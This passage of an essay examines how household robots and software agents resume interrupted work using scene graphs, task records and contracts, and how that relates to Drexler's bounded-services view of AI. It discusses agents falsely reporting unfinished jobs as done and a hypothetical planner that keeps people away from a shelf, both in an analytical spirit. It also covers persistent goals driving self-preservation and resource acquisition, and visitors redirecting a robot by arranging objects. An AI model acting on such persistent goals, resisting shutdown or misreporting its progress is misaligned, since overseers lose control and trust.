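The kitchen graph at 07:00 is compatible with many instructions besides "load the plates". For each one, the table shows whether the robot would have found a different scene in the morning if the user had given that instruction before 21:40.

| Instruction | Would the 07:00 graph be different? | What the robot should do at 07:00 |
|---|---|---|
| "Load the plates." | no | load five plates |
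| "Load the plates", then, after three, "Leave the rest." | no | leave the plates |
| "Load the plates, but I'll wash 7 and 8 by hand." | no | load three plates |
| "Load the plates, but don't start the machine until I'm up." | no | load five plates and wait |
| "Load the plates and add two squirts of rinse aid before you start the machine." | no | load five plates and add none, one or two squirts |
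| "Load the plates, starting with plate 8." | yes, plate_8 would be in the dishwasher | load the others |
| "Load the plates and shut the door after each one." | probably, the door would be shut | open the door and continue |
| "Put six jars on the shelf. I've promised the rest to a neighbour." | no | leave the jars |

The instruction about plate 8 shows that the order of steps can leave a mark halfway through a job even if it leaves none at the end. Once all eight plates are loaded, nobody could tell which went in first. As with the salt, some rinse aid may be in the machine, but the graph has no entry for it. The promise, the ban on starting the machine and the cancellation leave no trace in the room.

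The cancellation matters most for the plates, which earlier seemed safe to load without asking. Suppose that loading takes ten minutes, that users cancel five jobs in every 100 at the halfway point, and that a robot waits where it is after a cancellation. Now look at the first 100 minutes after each job starts. The 95 jobs that nobody cancels spend a total of 950 minutes partly done. The other five spend 25 minutes partly done before the cancellation and 475 minutes after it. If the power fails at a random moment and the dishwasher is partly loaded, the probability that the user has already cancelled is

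475 / (950 + 25 + 475) ≈ 0.33.

With a cancellation rate of only 5%, a job found half-done has a one-in-three chance of having been cancelled, because cancelled jobs stay half-done while the others soon finish. This lowers the probability that the user still wants the last five plates loaded from nearly 99% to about 66%. Guessing is better than asking only above 90%, so the robot should ask about the plates as well as the jars.

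## How much does an explicit task record add?

If the robot had stored one line, "load plates 1 to 8, cancelled by the user at 21:31", it could leave the last five plates on the counter without waking anyone to ask. Many robot systems now keep some kind of task record alongside the map, but their builders have described these records more often than they have tested them.

### What current systems keep beside the map

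*HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs humanoid robots and a wheeled two-armed robot. Its spatial memory is a map of floors, rooms, views and objects. Its temporal memory holds the active goal, the plan, the pending subgoals, which robot is assigned each part of the job, and any references the system hasn't yet resolved. Every action adds an entry with the command, the outcome and any failures, retries or user clarifications. When part of a job ends, the system also writes a short summary of the result and what changed in the room.

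Zhou and colleagues write that the stored goal and plan let a robot resume a long task after an interruption, but they measured only mapping and navigation. In a simulated search for household objects, the full system succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for an earlier navigation system with a similar map. This small gain can't be credited to the temporal memory, because the full system also checked its targets and monitored its own progress. The test also involved no interrupted jobs. For longer jobs, such as folding laundry, the paper shows example runs without success rates.

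*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) goes further by demonstrating a robot resuming an interrupted task. A key the robot needs to put away goes missing partway through an order. The robot keeps the unfinished goal, and when the key comes back, it looks at the scene again, places the key and completes the order. This shows the method can work, but a demonstration doesn't measure how often it fails, and a missing key is a milder interruption than a power cut.

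Other systems would discard the record before it could help at 07:00. Wang and colleagues save only general knowledge from Thea's notes on each task, such as the user's preferences and lessons about the robot's tools. A robot with this design might remember in the morning that it should move closer to a drawer that won't open, but not which drawer somebody had asked it to open. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) describes a robot that stores the name, start and end of every completed subtask, then clears the list for each new episode.

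The division between map and task is also appearing in tests. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026) has separate tasks for memory of the environment and memory of the work. In one, a robot inspects drawers while a pan heats, then has to go back and turn off the stove. A scene graph could list the stove as on, but that entry wouldn't show that the robot had agreed to turn it off, since a stove is also on when somebody is cooking.

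### Object states or progress?

If a robot knows its goal and remembers what has happened to each object, a separate record of its progress may be partly redundant. *MOST* (2026) tested this with versions of one robot policy that learned to track different things in memory. Each version attempted each of 16 simulated household tasks 30 times, for 480 runs per version.

| What the memory learned to track | Success |
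|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 57.9% |
| Object states and current subtask, judged from the present view alone | 56.5% |
| Past images, with no labels | 63.3% |
| Object states over time | 66.0% |
| Subtasks over time | 67.1% |
| Object states and subtasks over time | 68.8% |

Adding a record of subtasks to the record of object states raised success by 2.7 percentage points, or 13 runs in 480, which could easily be chance. The two records overlap, because a record that a cup has moved from the counter to the sink also shows that the robot has finished moving it. Judging the state from the present view alone was no better than having no memory, so history still mattered. Every version received the instruction and worked within one episode, so the result applies only to a robot that has already been given its task.

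An average over many tasks can also hide a large effect on a few. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) removed the record of the robot's route, and average success over 16 tasks fell by 11.5 points. Success fell by 68.0 points on the two tasks that required the route and by 3.4 points on the other 14. In RMBench, Mem-0's record of completed subtasks was also vital for the tasks that needed several past observations. A task record therefore helps a great deal with jobs like counting button presses and very little with jobs whose progress is visible.

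A record in words can also omit things the robot needs. Dong and colleagues compared ways of passing a job's history to the controller that moves the robot's arm. The robot succeeded 17.7% of the time without past observations, 40.4% when the controller received only a sentence naming the current subtask, and 52.3% when the controller received the model's internal representation of the history. The sentence gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the internal representation gave.

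### Goals that a user suspends

Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, test whether a robot's planner can keep track of several jobs while the user changes them. They write the full situation at time *t* as

*sᵗ* = (*wᵗ*, *zᵗ*), with *zᵗ* = (*Gᵗ*, *Rᵗ*).

Here *w* is the physical state and *z* is the task state. *G* contains the goals, including suspended ones, and each goal's priority, assigned robots and progress. *R* contains rules the user has given along the way, such as where to store a kind of object by default. The kitchen at 07:00 has one *w* but many possible values of *z*.

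The benchmark has 12 families of simulated jobs, including laundry, deliveries and making coffee, for one to three robots. The researchers started with 99 basic tasks and made versions in which the user changes the mission, a skill fails, or the user suspends a goal and returns to it later. Each has three wordings, for a total of 1,254 episodes. The planner receives reports about objects and actions instead of camera images, so the benchmark tests its decisions and not its vision. The planner has to work out *z* from the conversation and the reports.

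The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, to compare ways of keeping track of *z*. In one version, the model read the whole history and chose the actions. In the others, a second component described the task state and the model acted on that description.

| Source of the task state | Result compared with reading the whole history |
|---|---|
| A paragraph that a model rewrites at every step | worse |
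| A structured list that a model updates by adding and removing goals | worse |
| A correct list of completed and remaining goals from the simulator | better |

A correct task record was more useful than the full history it summarized, but the model was not good enough to write one. If its record left something out, the model choosing the actions could not recover. However, this model was weak at the whole benchmark, completing only 5.7% of undisturbed episodes with the full history, 3.0% with the last 32 messages and 1.0% with the last eight. A stronger model might well keep a record that is more useful than the full history.

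Stronger models also have trouble with suspended goals. In episodes with several robots, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL successfully resumed 12 of the 21 goals (57%) it should have returned to. A small Qwen model trained on similar tasks resumed none of 12, and wrongly cancelled or reassigned robots in 22 of 27 decisions about interruptions. GPT-6.1-SOL completed 74.3% of undisturbed jobs with several robots, so resuming looks harder for it than ordinary work, although the first figure counts resumed goals and the second counts completed jobs. Across the wider set of interrupted episodes, however, the small model kept a larger share of its undisturbed successes than the frontier models did.

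A user caused these interruptions by changing the order of work. The robots did not restart, and the user had told them about every suspended goal. The kitchen robot might therefore fail to act on its task record at 07:00, even if the record is complete.

### The unsent receipt

A robot's goal and an accurate picture of the present may not show which actions it must not repeat. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in software agents, where a stronger model takes over a job that a cheap one started. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment goes through. The second model takes over before the receipt has gone out.

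If the second model starts again, it pays twice. If it picks another invoice, it ignores the user's choice, and if it reports success, nobody gets the receipt. It has to complete the residual task, which is what remains to be done after an interruption, including what the agent must not undo or repeat. A continuation σ from the present state *s* is valid if

Exec(σ; *s*) ∧ Preserve(σ; *F*) ∧ Complete(σ; *O*).

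The agent must be able to carry out σ from the current state, and σ must respect the fixed progress *F* and meet every open obligation in *O*. Fixed progress includes choices and completed effects. The same parts would apply to the dishwasher if the user had said, "Load the plates and add two squirts of rinse aid, but I'll wash 7 and 8 by hand."

| Part of the residual task | Invoice | Dishwasher, after one squirt | Does the kitchen graph contain it? |
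|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | pay INV-42 and no other | leave plates 7 and 8 | no |
| Completed effects | INV-42 is paid | plates 1 to 3 are in, one squirt added | the plates but not the squirt |
| Open obligations | send the receipt | load plates 4 to 6, add one squirt | no |

Deng and colleagues' system writes this list, which they call a contract, before the second model proposes anything, so the second model can't drop an obligation by leaving it out. The second model must then propose all the remaining work, and software rejects any proposal that misses an obligation or repeats a completed effect. An obligation counts as met only when the live system returns evidence, such as confirmation that the email was sent.

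On five sets of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini followed by GPT-5.5 averaged 70.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, at 34.6% of the cost. The difference in accuracy is small, and much of the saving comes from using a cheaper model for the early work. A separate comparison, in which all versions took over from the same points, better measures the contract's contribution.

| What the stronger model had at the handover | Average score | Total cost |
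|---|---|---|
| No contract | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| Contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| Contract, and a plan for the whole remainder | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Contract, plan, and checks before and during execution | 70.8% | $38.80 |

The contract alone added 3.2 points and cut the cost by about a third. Planning and checking added another 8.7 points, but some of that gain also depended on the contract, because the software could not have checked a plan for missing work without a list of what the task required.

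The contracts were also sometimes incomplete. In an audit, the system recorded all 50 choices users confirmed, but only 62 of 68 required changes. For the six it missed, the request implied the change without naming the item. Later checks caught four, and in the other two cases the system reported an unfinished job as finished.

A household robot would probably benefit less from the same method. A payment system returns a receipt that software can read, while a robot has to judge from its camera whether a plate went in. If the task record wrongly marked the work as done, the robot would skip it.

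### What the robot should write down

A robot's own notes may leave out the fact it will need most. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) tested this in a small simulation at the software company Corvic. An agent moved database tables one at a time, discovered a setting it had to keep using, started a long job and stopped. When it returned, it had to report the job's number, the number of tables it had moved, the next table and the setting. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent got all four right.

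| What the agent had when it resumed | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Its own note, with no list of what to include | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Its own note, with a list of the four facts to include | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A vague note, such as "waiting for the job to finish" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the agent had everything it needed except the number of tables it had moved. It hadn't written that number down because it could count the tables from its history, but the history was gone after the restart. The checklist worked perfectly, but it listed in advance the facts the agent would need for the test. A designer who writes a checklist for a home has to guess which facts the robot will need.

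For the kitchen, the list should at least include the request, who made it, the goal condition, any exceptions or bans, counts of actions that leave no trace, and whether the job is active, suspended, finished or cancelled. It should also include the evidence for each completed step. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 jobs that agents had delegated on Corvic's own system. Three had failed, but the system had marked them as done because the agent doing the work had stopped.

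The timing of the entries also matters. Suppose the power fails around the second squirt of rinse aid. If the robot writes an entry only after each squirt, the record may show one when the machine has received two, and the robot will add a third. If it writes the entry beforehand, the record may show two when the machine has received one, and the robot will add no more. If it writes "starting squirt 2" before and "finished squirt 2" after, it may still not know whether the second squirt happened, but a start without a finish will show that this one step is in doubt, so the robot can check the level of the bottle or ask.

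### Restarting the same job three ways

To test directly whether world memory carries a goal, researchers would interrupt a robot, restart it from the same moment with each of three records, and compare what it does. The records would be: (a) the scene graph alone, (b) the graph and the original goal, and (c) the graph, the goal and a log of events, including anything the user said later. No published robot study appears to have compared all three.

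The closest study, *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), tested coding agents. It interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and froze the half-finished code. A second agent then took over the code with the original request and either nothing else, the full log of the first agent's work, or one of two kinds of short notes. The study repeated this with three models as the second agent.

| Record added to the code and the request | Reduction in the median number of steps | Gain in tasks solved |
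|---|---|---|
| Full log | 57–59% | 6.1 to 14.9 points |
| Short notes | 20–46% | 1.1 to 10.5 points |

This is close to a comparison of (b) with (c). The log reliably saved work, because agents without it repeated tests and re-read files to find out what had already happened. It had less effect on whether agents finished the task. At the 110 points where the code still needed work, agents with only the code and the request solved 14–24% of tasks, and the best type of record raised this to 24–28%. The study has no equivalent of (a), because every agent had the request. It also includes no cancellations by users.

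Among robot studies, *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its benchmark has 80,417 episodes in which a robot interrupts a series of errands for a more urgent one and later returns to the series. But the benchmark repeats the next unfinished instruction when the robot returns, so the robot has to find its target again but doesn't have to remember what it was.

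A kitchen version could run in simulation, where a tester can copy the room at the power cut and restart it three times. The planner and graph should be identical each time, and the robot should keep nothing else. Some pairs of jobs should pass through the same scene, and the user should cancel or reverse some jobs halfway. The table shows what the earlier arguments predict for the case with six jars on the shelf and for the rinse aid.

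| Before the power cut | (a) Graph alone | (b) Graph and original goal | (c) Graph, goal and event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot was filling the shelf | can't tell | fills it | fills it |
| The robot was clearing the shelf | can't tell | clears it | clears it |
| The user cancelled the filling job | can't tell | fills it, wrongly | leaves it alone |
| The user changed "fill" to "clear" | can't tell | fills it, wrongly | clears it |
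| The robot had added one of two squirts | can't tell | can't tell how many to add | adds one |

In condition (a), a goal-agnostic planner would do nothing, while a language model might guess or ask. If a language model did better than chance at telling the filling jobs from the clearing jobs, the graph would contain a clue missing from these arguments.

The choice of interruption points could distort the result. If the tester cuts the power only while the robot is working, the test will contain no cancelled jobs, because a robot stops working after a cancellation. The random moments should cover the whole evening. On a real robot, some moments are unsafe. *CIRRA* (2026) labels each of a robot's skills by when it can stop. Walking can stop at any time, and swapping the items on two plates can stop after each placement, but a robot interrupted while putting a ball into a can it is holding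 would drop one of them. Waiting for a safe point would prevent the drop, but the test would then miss the half-finished actions that are hardest to log.

The tester should score completed work, unwanted actions and requests for clarification separately, because a robot that never moves gets every cancelled job right, and one that always asks may never make an unwanted move. In an invented example that combines the three scores, 100 filling jobs are interrupted. The user still wants 60, has cancelled 30 and has reversed 10. Each job has six jars on the shelf and six in the box. As before, answering a question takes the user as much effort as moving one jar. The figures are jar moves saved for the user.

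| Robot | 60 still wanted | 30 cancelled | 10 reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph alone, does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graph and original goal, never asks | 360 | −180 | −60 | 120 |
| Graph alone, always asks | 300 | −30 | 50 | 320 |
| Graph, goal and accurate event log | 360 | 0 | 60 | 420 |

The robot that has only the graph and asks the user does better than the robot that carries on with the original goal, because a robot with an outdated goal acts on it without checking and makes mistakes. The robot with an accurate log does best, but it saves only 100 moves compared with asking, one for each of the 100 questions. For a job like the jars, a task record saves one question if the user is awake and remembers the answer. It is more useful for the rinse aid, because the user probably wasn't counting the squirts.

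## Does a robot that resumes from world memory have a lasting goal?

If the robot loads the last five plates at 07:00, it finishes work begun in an earlier episode, so it may seem to have had the same goal all night. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued for building advanced AI from parts whose goals end with each task, because many of the dangers people fear come from systems that pursue a goal indefinitely. A robot that resumes unfinished jobs it finds in its surroundings may not fit that design.

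### Services that finish

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own aims. A very good translation system, for example, might draw on history, psychology and geophysics, but once it has translated a text, it has nothing left to do. A system with a goal about the indefinite future has reason to keep itself running, protect its goal from changes and acquire resources, because these help with almost any long-term goal, but they would be wasted effort for a task of limited scope and duration.

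Rohin Shah, who led the experiments with vases and apples, summarized the report under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His summary defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". It also includes episodic reinforcement-learning agents, which act in runs of limited length. An earlier version of the LessWrong wiki entry *AI Services (CAIS)* repeated that line. The entry now contrasts services with agents that pursue open-ended goals over an unlimited period. On this reading, a household robot that stops and clears its working memory after each job is a service.

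Drexler's text mostly supports the reading. It describes services as "episodic" and treats continuous existence as something organisms need but AI systems can do without. It also notes that digital memory is separate from the program that uses it, so engineers can separate performing a task from accumulating knowledge. But an episode limits only how long one run lasts, not how many later runs continue the same work.

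Household robots may need that continuity. *Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the episode is the wrong unit for judging them, because carrying out a thirty-step kitchen instruction once is very different from keeping a kitchen in order for a month. It is a position paper without experiments, but the difference is familiar from everyday life.

### What memory does to the limit

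A scene graph alone changes little. It helps a goal-agnostic planner as geophysics helps the translator, by improving the work without adding any.

A task record carries a goal into the next episode, but the goal can still be small. The goal "Plates 1 to 8 in dishwasher_1" takes about ten minutes of work in total, whether the robot does it in one episode or two, and the job ends when the last plate is in.

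Limiting the length of each episode doesn't limit the total time a robot spends on a job if it looks for unfinished jobs at every restart. Suppose each episode lasts at most 30 minutes. After *n* episodes, the robot may have spent up to 30*n* minutes on the same job, and nothing limits *n*. If somebody leaves a jar on the table every evening and the robot returns it to the shelf every morning, the job never ends, even though each episode is short.

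Drexler's concern about self-preservation depends more on how far ahead the planner looks than on how far back its memory goes. A planner that compares plans only up to the end of the episode gains nothing by preventing a later shutdown, even if its graph covers ten years. A planner that looked a month ahead might find that keeping the family away from the shelf would keep it full longer. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves, but denies that high capability requires such goals.

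Memory can also join short plans into a long one. Shah's summary raises the possibility that a trained policy could use external memory to run its own planning process. A robot might save a week-long plan and carry out one piece per episode. In the comments, Wei Dai objects that a planning service with a time limit could still produce a plan with harmful, unlimited effects. Shah replies that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan, where people could find them more easily, but admits to being unable to say exactly why this is better.

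In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) raises the related objection that a service coordinating many others would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler still called persistent memory optional but conceded that general agentic systems might be easier to build than the report had suggested.

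### Whose goal is it?

The plate-loading goal most obviously belongs to the person who asked for it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk published by EA Global, Drexler described AI systems as doing "something that someone supposedly wants". *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which has to work out how to reach a destination the rider sets. If the taxi broke down and another finished the trip, the destination would still be the rider's choice. On this view, the user had the goal all night, and the robot's restart matters no more than the change of taxi.

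This works less well when nobody has asked for anything. The robot in the apple test harvested apples without a stated task, although Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that today's systems will sit there forever if nobody asks them anything. And if the jars were meant for the food bank, a robot that puts them on the shelf is pursuing a goal that nobody in the house has.

Even if the buyer asked in advance for a robot that finishes whatever is half-done, that request is close to the open-ended goals that Drexler contrasts with services, because it has no end date and covers jobs the buyer never imagined. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists when people would want agents among the topics that Drexler says little about. A household tired of giving instructions may want one.

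Another view is that the goal belongs to the whole system of memory, planner and rules, since no part of it would load a plate alone. Tallam (2026) makes a similar point in *Layered Mutability* about persistent software agents, whose behaviour depends on memory and other changeable internal conditions as well as on the current prompt. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* agrees that language models lack preferences that stay consistent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software tries to give them some.

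Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that a system can keep a model of the world without having a lasting "self" that wants to survive, but accepts in a footnote that some designs create "persistent goal-maintenance". A robot that searches its graph for unfinished work at every restart seems to have such a design.

It is hard to decide what counts as part of the system. Ward's requirement that a contribution be specific excludes the position of the counter, but Drexler objects to treating even a set of services as one agent, because an outsider can deal with an adviser and not with its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent. This is a good argument about services that compete or check each other, but it is weaker for the kitchen robot, whose parts share one memory and control one body.

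A more modest view is that "the robot has a goal" is only a useful description of what the robot does. Drexler similarly says that attributing a "will" to an economy or an ecosystem may be a helpful perspective, but doesn't make the economy a willful agent. If someone moves plate_4 to the table, a person who assumes the robot wants the plates in the dishwasher can predict that the robot will still load plate_4, without knowing anything about its software.

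But two robots that work differently can fit the same description. A robot that reads its job from a task record and one that infers the job from the scene will both normally load five plates. If the user deletes the record, only the robot that reads it will stop, so someone who needs to stop a robot has to know which kind it is.

### Changing one part at a time

An owner could test this by changing the room, the graph, the standing rules and the task record one at a time. A change redirects the robot if the objects end up arranged differently. Moving plate_6 to the table doesn't redirect it, because the robot takes a different route but still puts the plate in the dishwasher.

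Suppose two hypothetical robots are in the kitchen at 07:00. The waiting robot's planner accepts goals only from its task record, which contains "plates 1 to 8 in dishwasher_1, active". The inferring robot has no task record. It works out what the job was from a standing rule that dirty plates go in the dishwasher and clean plates go on the counter, unless it finds an explicit request, which it follows instead. Both robots look at the plates before moving them and correct the graph if it is wrong.

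| Change | Waiting robot | Inferring robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | loads five plates | loads five plates |
| Room: someone washes all eight plates by hand and puts them back | loads five clean plates | takes three plates out |
| Graph: someone changes "dirty" to "clean", but the plates are still dirty | loads five plates | corrects the graph, then loads five plates |
| Standing rule: dirty plates now go in the sink | loads five plates | puts all eight plates in the sink |
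| Task record: now contains "plates 1 to 8 on counter_1, active" | takes three plates out | takes three plates out |
| Task record: deleted | does nothing | loads five plates, since it had no record to lose |

Only the task record redirects the waiting robot. If the user wrote the record, the goal can reasonably be called the user's, with the robot storing it. The robot can do something stupid, such as loading clean plates, while still following the record.

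The inferring robot never had last night's goal. Its lasting goal is to put dirty plates in the dishwasher and clean ones on the counter, so on an ordinary morning it gets the same result as a robot that kept last night's goal. The difference appears if someone washes the plates by hand, because the inferring robot then puts them on the counter. If the robot used a language model's general knowledge instead of a written rule, the tester would have to swap the model.

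The graph had no lasting effect because the robots checked it against the room. An inferring robot that trusted its graph would instead load the clean plates that the graph still listed as dirty and take out the dirty plates that it listed as clean.

Changing one part at a time can also miss a backup source of goals. Suppose the inferring robot did have last night's task record. It would load the same five plates even after losing the record. But while the record was there, changing the room or the rule would make no difference, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the record was the robot's only source of goals. The tester should therefore also change parts in combination. With an original and a changed version of each of the four parts, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

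### Deleted records and rearranged rooms

A user who deletes "load the plates" at 21:31 probably thinks this cancels the job. It does for the waiting robot, but the inferring robot sees dirty plates at 07:00 and loads them anyway. Wiping the scene graph as well would only delay the inferring robot, because it would look around the kitchen and rebuild the graph. To stop it, the user would have to put the plates away, change the rule or leave an instruction not to touch them.

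Anyone who can move things can give the inferring robot work. A guest who washes the plates by hand may cause it to unload the dishwasher, which is harmless. But if the robot also finishes half-done packing, a visitor with no password or access to its software could leave an open box by the door with one laptop in it, and the robot might add the other laptops.

Something similar can happen with AI agents on the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* discusses a finding by the AI company Anthropic that some shopping sites turn search queries into permanent public pages. Agents taking a web-research test left their queries on such pages, where later agents could find them. Blocking particular addresses was not enough to prevent this. The finding shows that traces can reach later agents, but not that the traces redirect those agents. A commenter asks what an agent would do with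 the information.

The robot also can't tell from the scene what a user meant by "stop". The user might want it to pause because the phone rang and the dishwasher was too loud, or to cancel the task because they had decided to keep the plates out for a school project. In both cases, five plates are left on the counter.

The robot could simply wait after an unclear "stop". If the user meant a pause, waiting costs one repeated request, which takes as much effort as moving one plate. If the robot resumes and the user had cancelled, the user has to take five plates out. With a probability *p* that the user meant a pause, resuming is better only if

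5(1 − *p*) < *p*,

which requires *p* to be above 5/6, or about 83%. Unless a household nearly always means "pause", the robot should wait.

### Four remedies

The robot could ask before it acts, record cancellations, act only on a short list of states, or let old jobs expire, and these remedies solve different problems.

| Remedy | User deleted the task record | Someone rearranged the room | User said "stop" |
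|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | user can say no | user may notice that the question is odd | user can explain |
| Record cancellations | works if deleting the job leaves a cancellation behind | no help | works if pauses and cancellations have separate entries |
| Limit which states trigger action | works unless the state is on the list | works unless the new state is on the list | robot waits unless the state is on the list |
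| Let old jobs expire | works after the deadline | no help if the new arrangement looks recent | turns a pause into a cancellation at the deadline |

Asking is the most general remedy, but it gets annoying. If the plates for the school project stay on the counter for two weeks and the robot doesn't save the answer, it will ask 14 times. He and colleagues propose counting both the questions a robot asks per hour of service and the questions people ignore. They would also penalize a robot that avoids mistakes by hardly doing anything.

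The record of a cancellation has to stay in memory after the job is gone. Database engineers call this kind of record a tombstone. It also needs an end condition, because "don't load plates 4 to 8" would still apply after the next dinner. "Don't load plates 4 to 8 until someone uses them again" would work better, if the robot can detect when that happens.

Tombstones, the records of cancelled jobs, can conflict with privacy. He and his colleagues want users to be able to delete what a robot remembers and mark some things as never to be stored. They also want the robot to log cancellations. A user who asks the robot to forget a job may want both the record deleted and the work stopped, but the robot must remember something to leave the plates alone. The tombstone could leave out who gave the order and why.

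A short list of permitted triggers suits jobs where waiting is dangerous and a mistake does little harm, such as turning off a tap that is flooding the floor. Dirty plates could be on the list in some homes. Half-filled boxes probably shouldn't be on the list in any home, because they are easy to misread and easy for other people to set up. The list reduces the ways to redirect the robot by changing the room, but anyone who can produce a listed state can still redirect it.

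Expiry is easy to apply to a task record. With an eight-hour limit, a job interrupted at 21:40 expires at 05:40, before the robot restarts. With a 24-hour limit, it is still active at breakfast. But if the robot infers its jobs from the scene, expiry has to apply to the scene as well, and the kitchen graph stores only when the robot last saw each object. A week-old pile of plates looks recent because its time is updated whenever the robot sees it. The graph would also need to record when the plates first reached their present state, and the robot should not infer a job from anything that has been in its present state for longer than the limit.

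Nobody seems to have compared these remedies on a real robot. He et al. outline a 72-hour trial in a mock apartment or office that could make part of this comparison. Between hours 36 and 48, something helpful that the robot has been doing unasked becomes unwelcome, and testers measure how long the robot takes to adapt. He et al. also suggest recording how often deletions fail and how often the robot repeats a mistake that someone has already corrected. A version for interrupted jobs could use the plates example. Testers would delete the task record, leave the kitchen as it is, and restart the robot on three mornings in a row.

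For most household jobs, the safest approach is to let the robot infer unfinished tasks freely but use them only to ask the user a question. The user can answer "Should I load the other five plates?" in a second. If the answer is yes, the robot creates a new task record with an expiry time. If it is no, the robot records a cancellation that lasts until someone uses the plates again.
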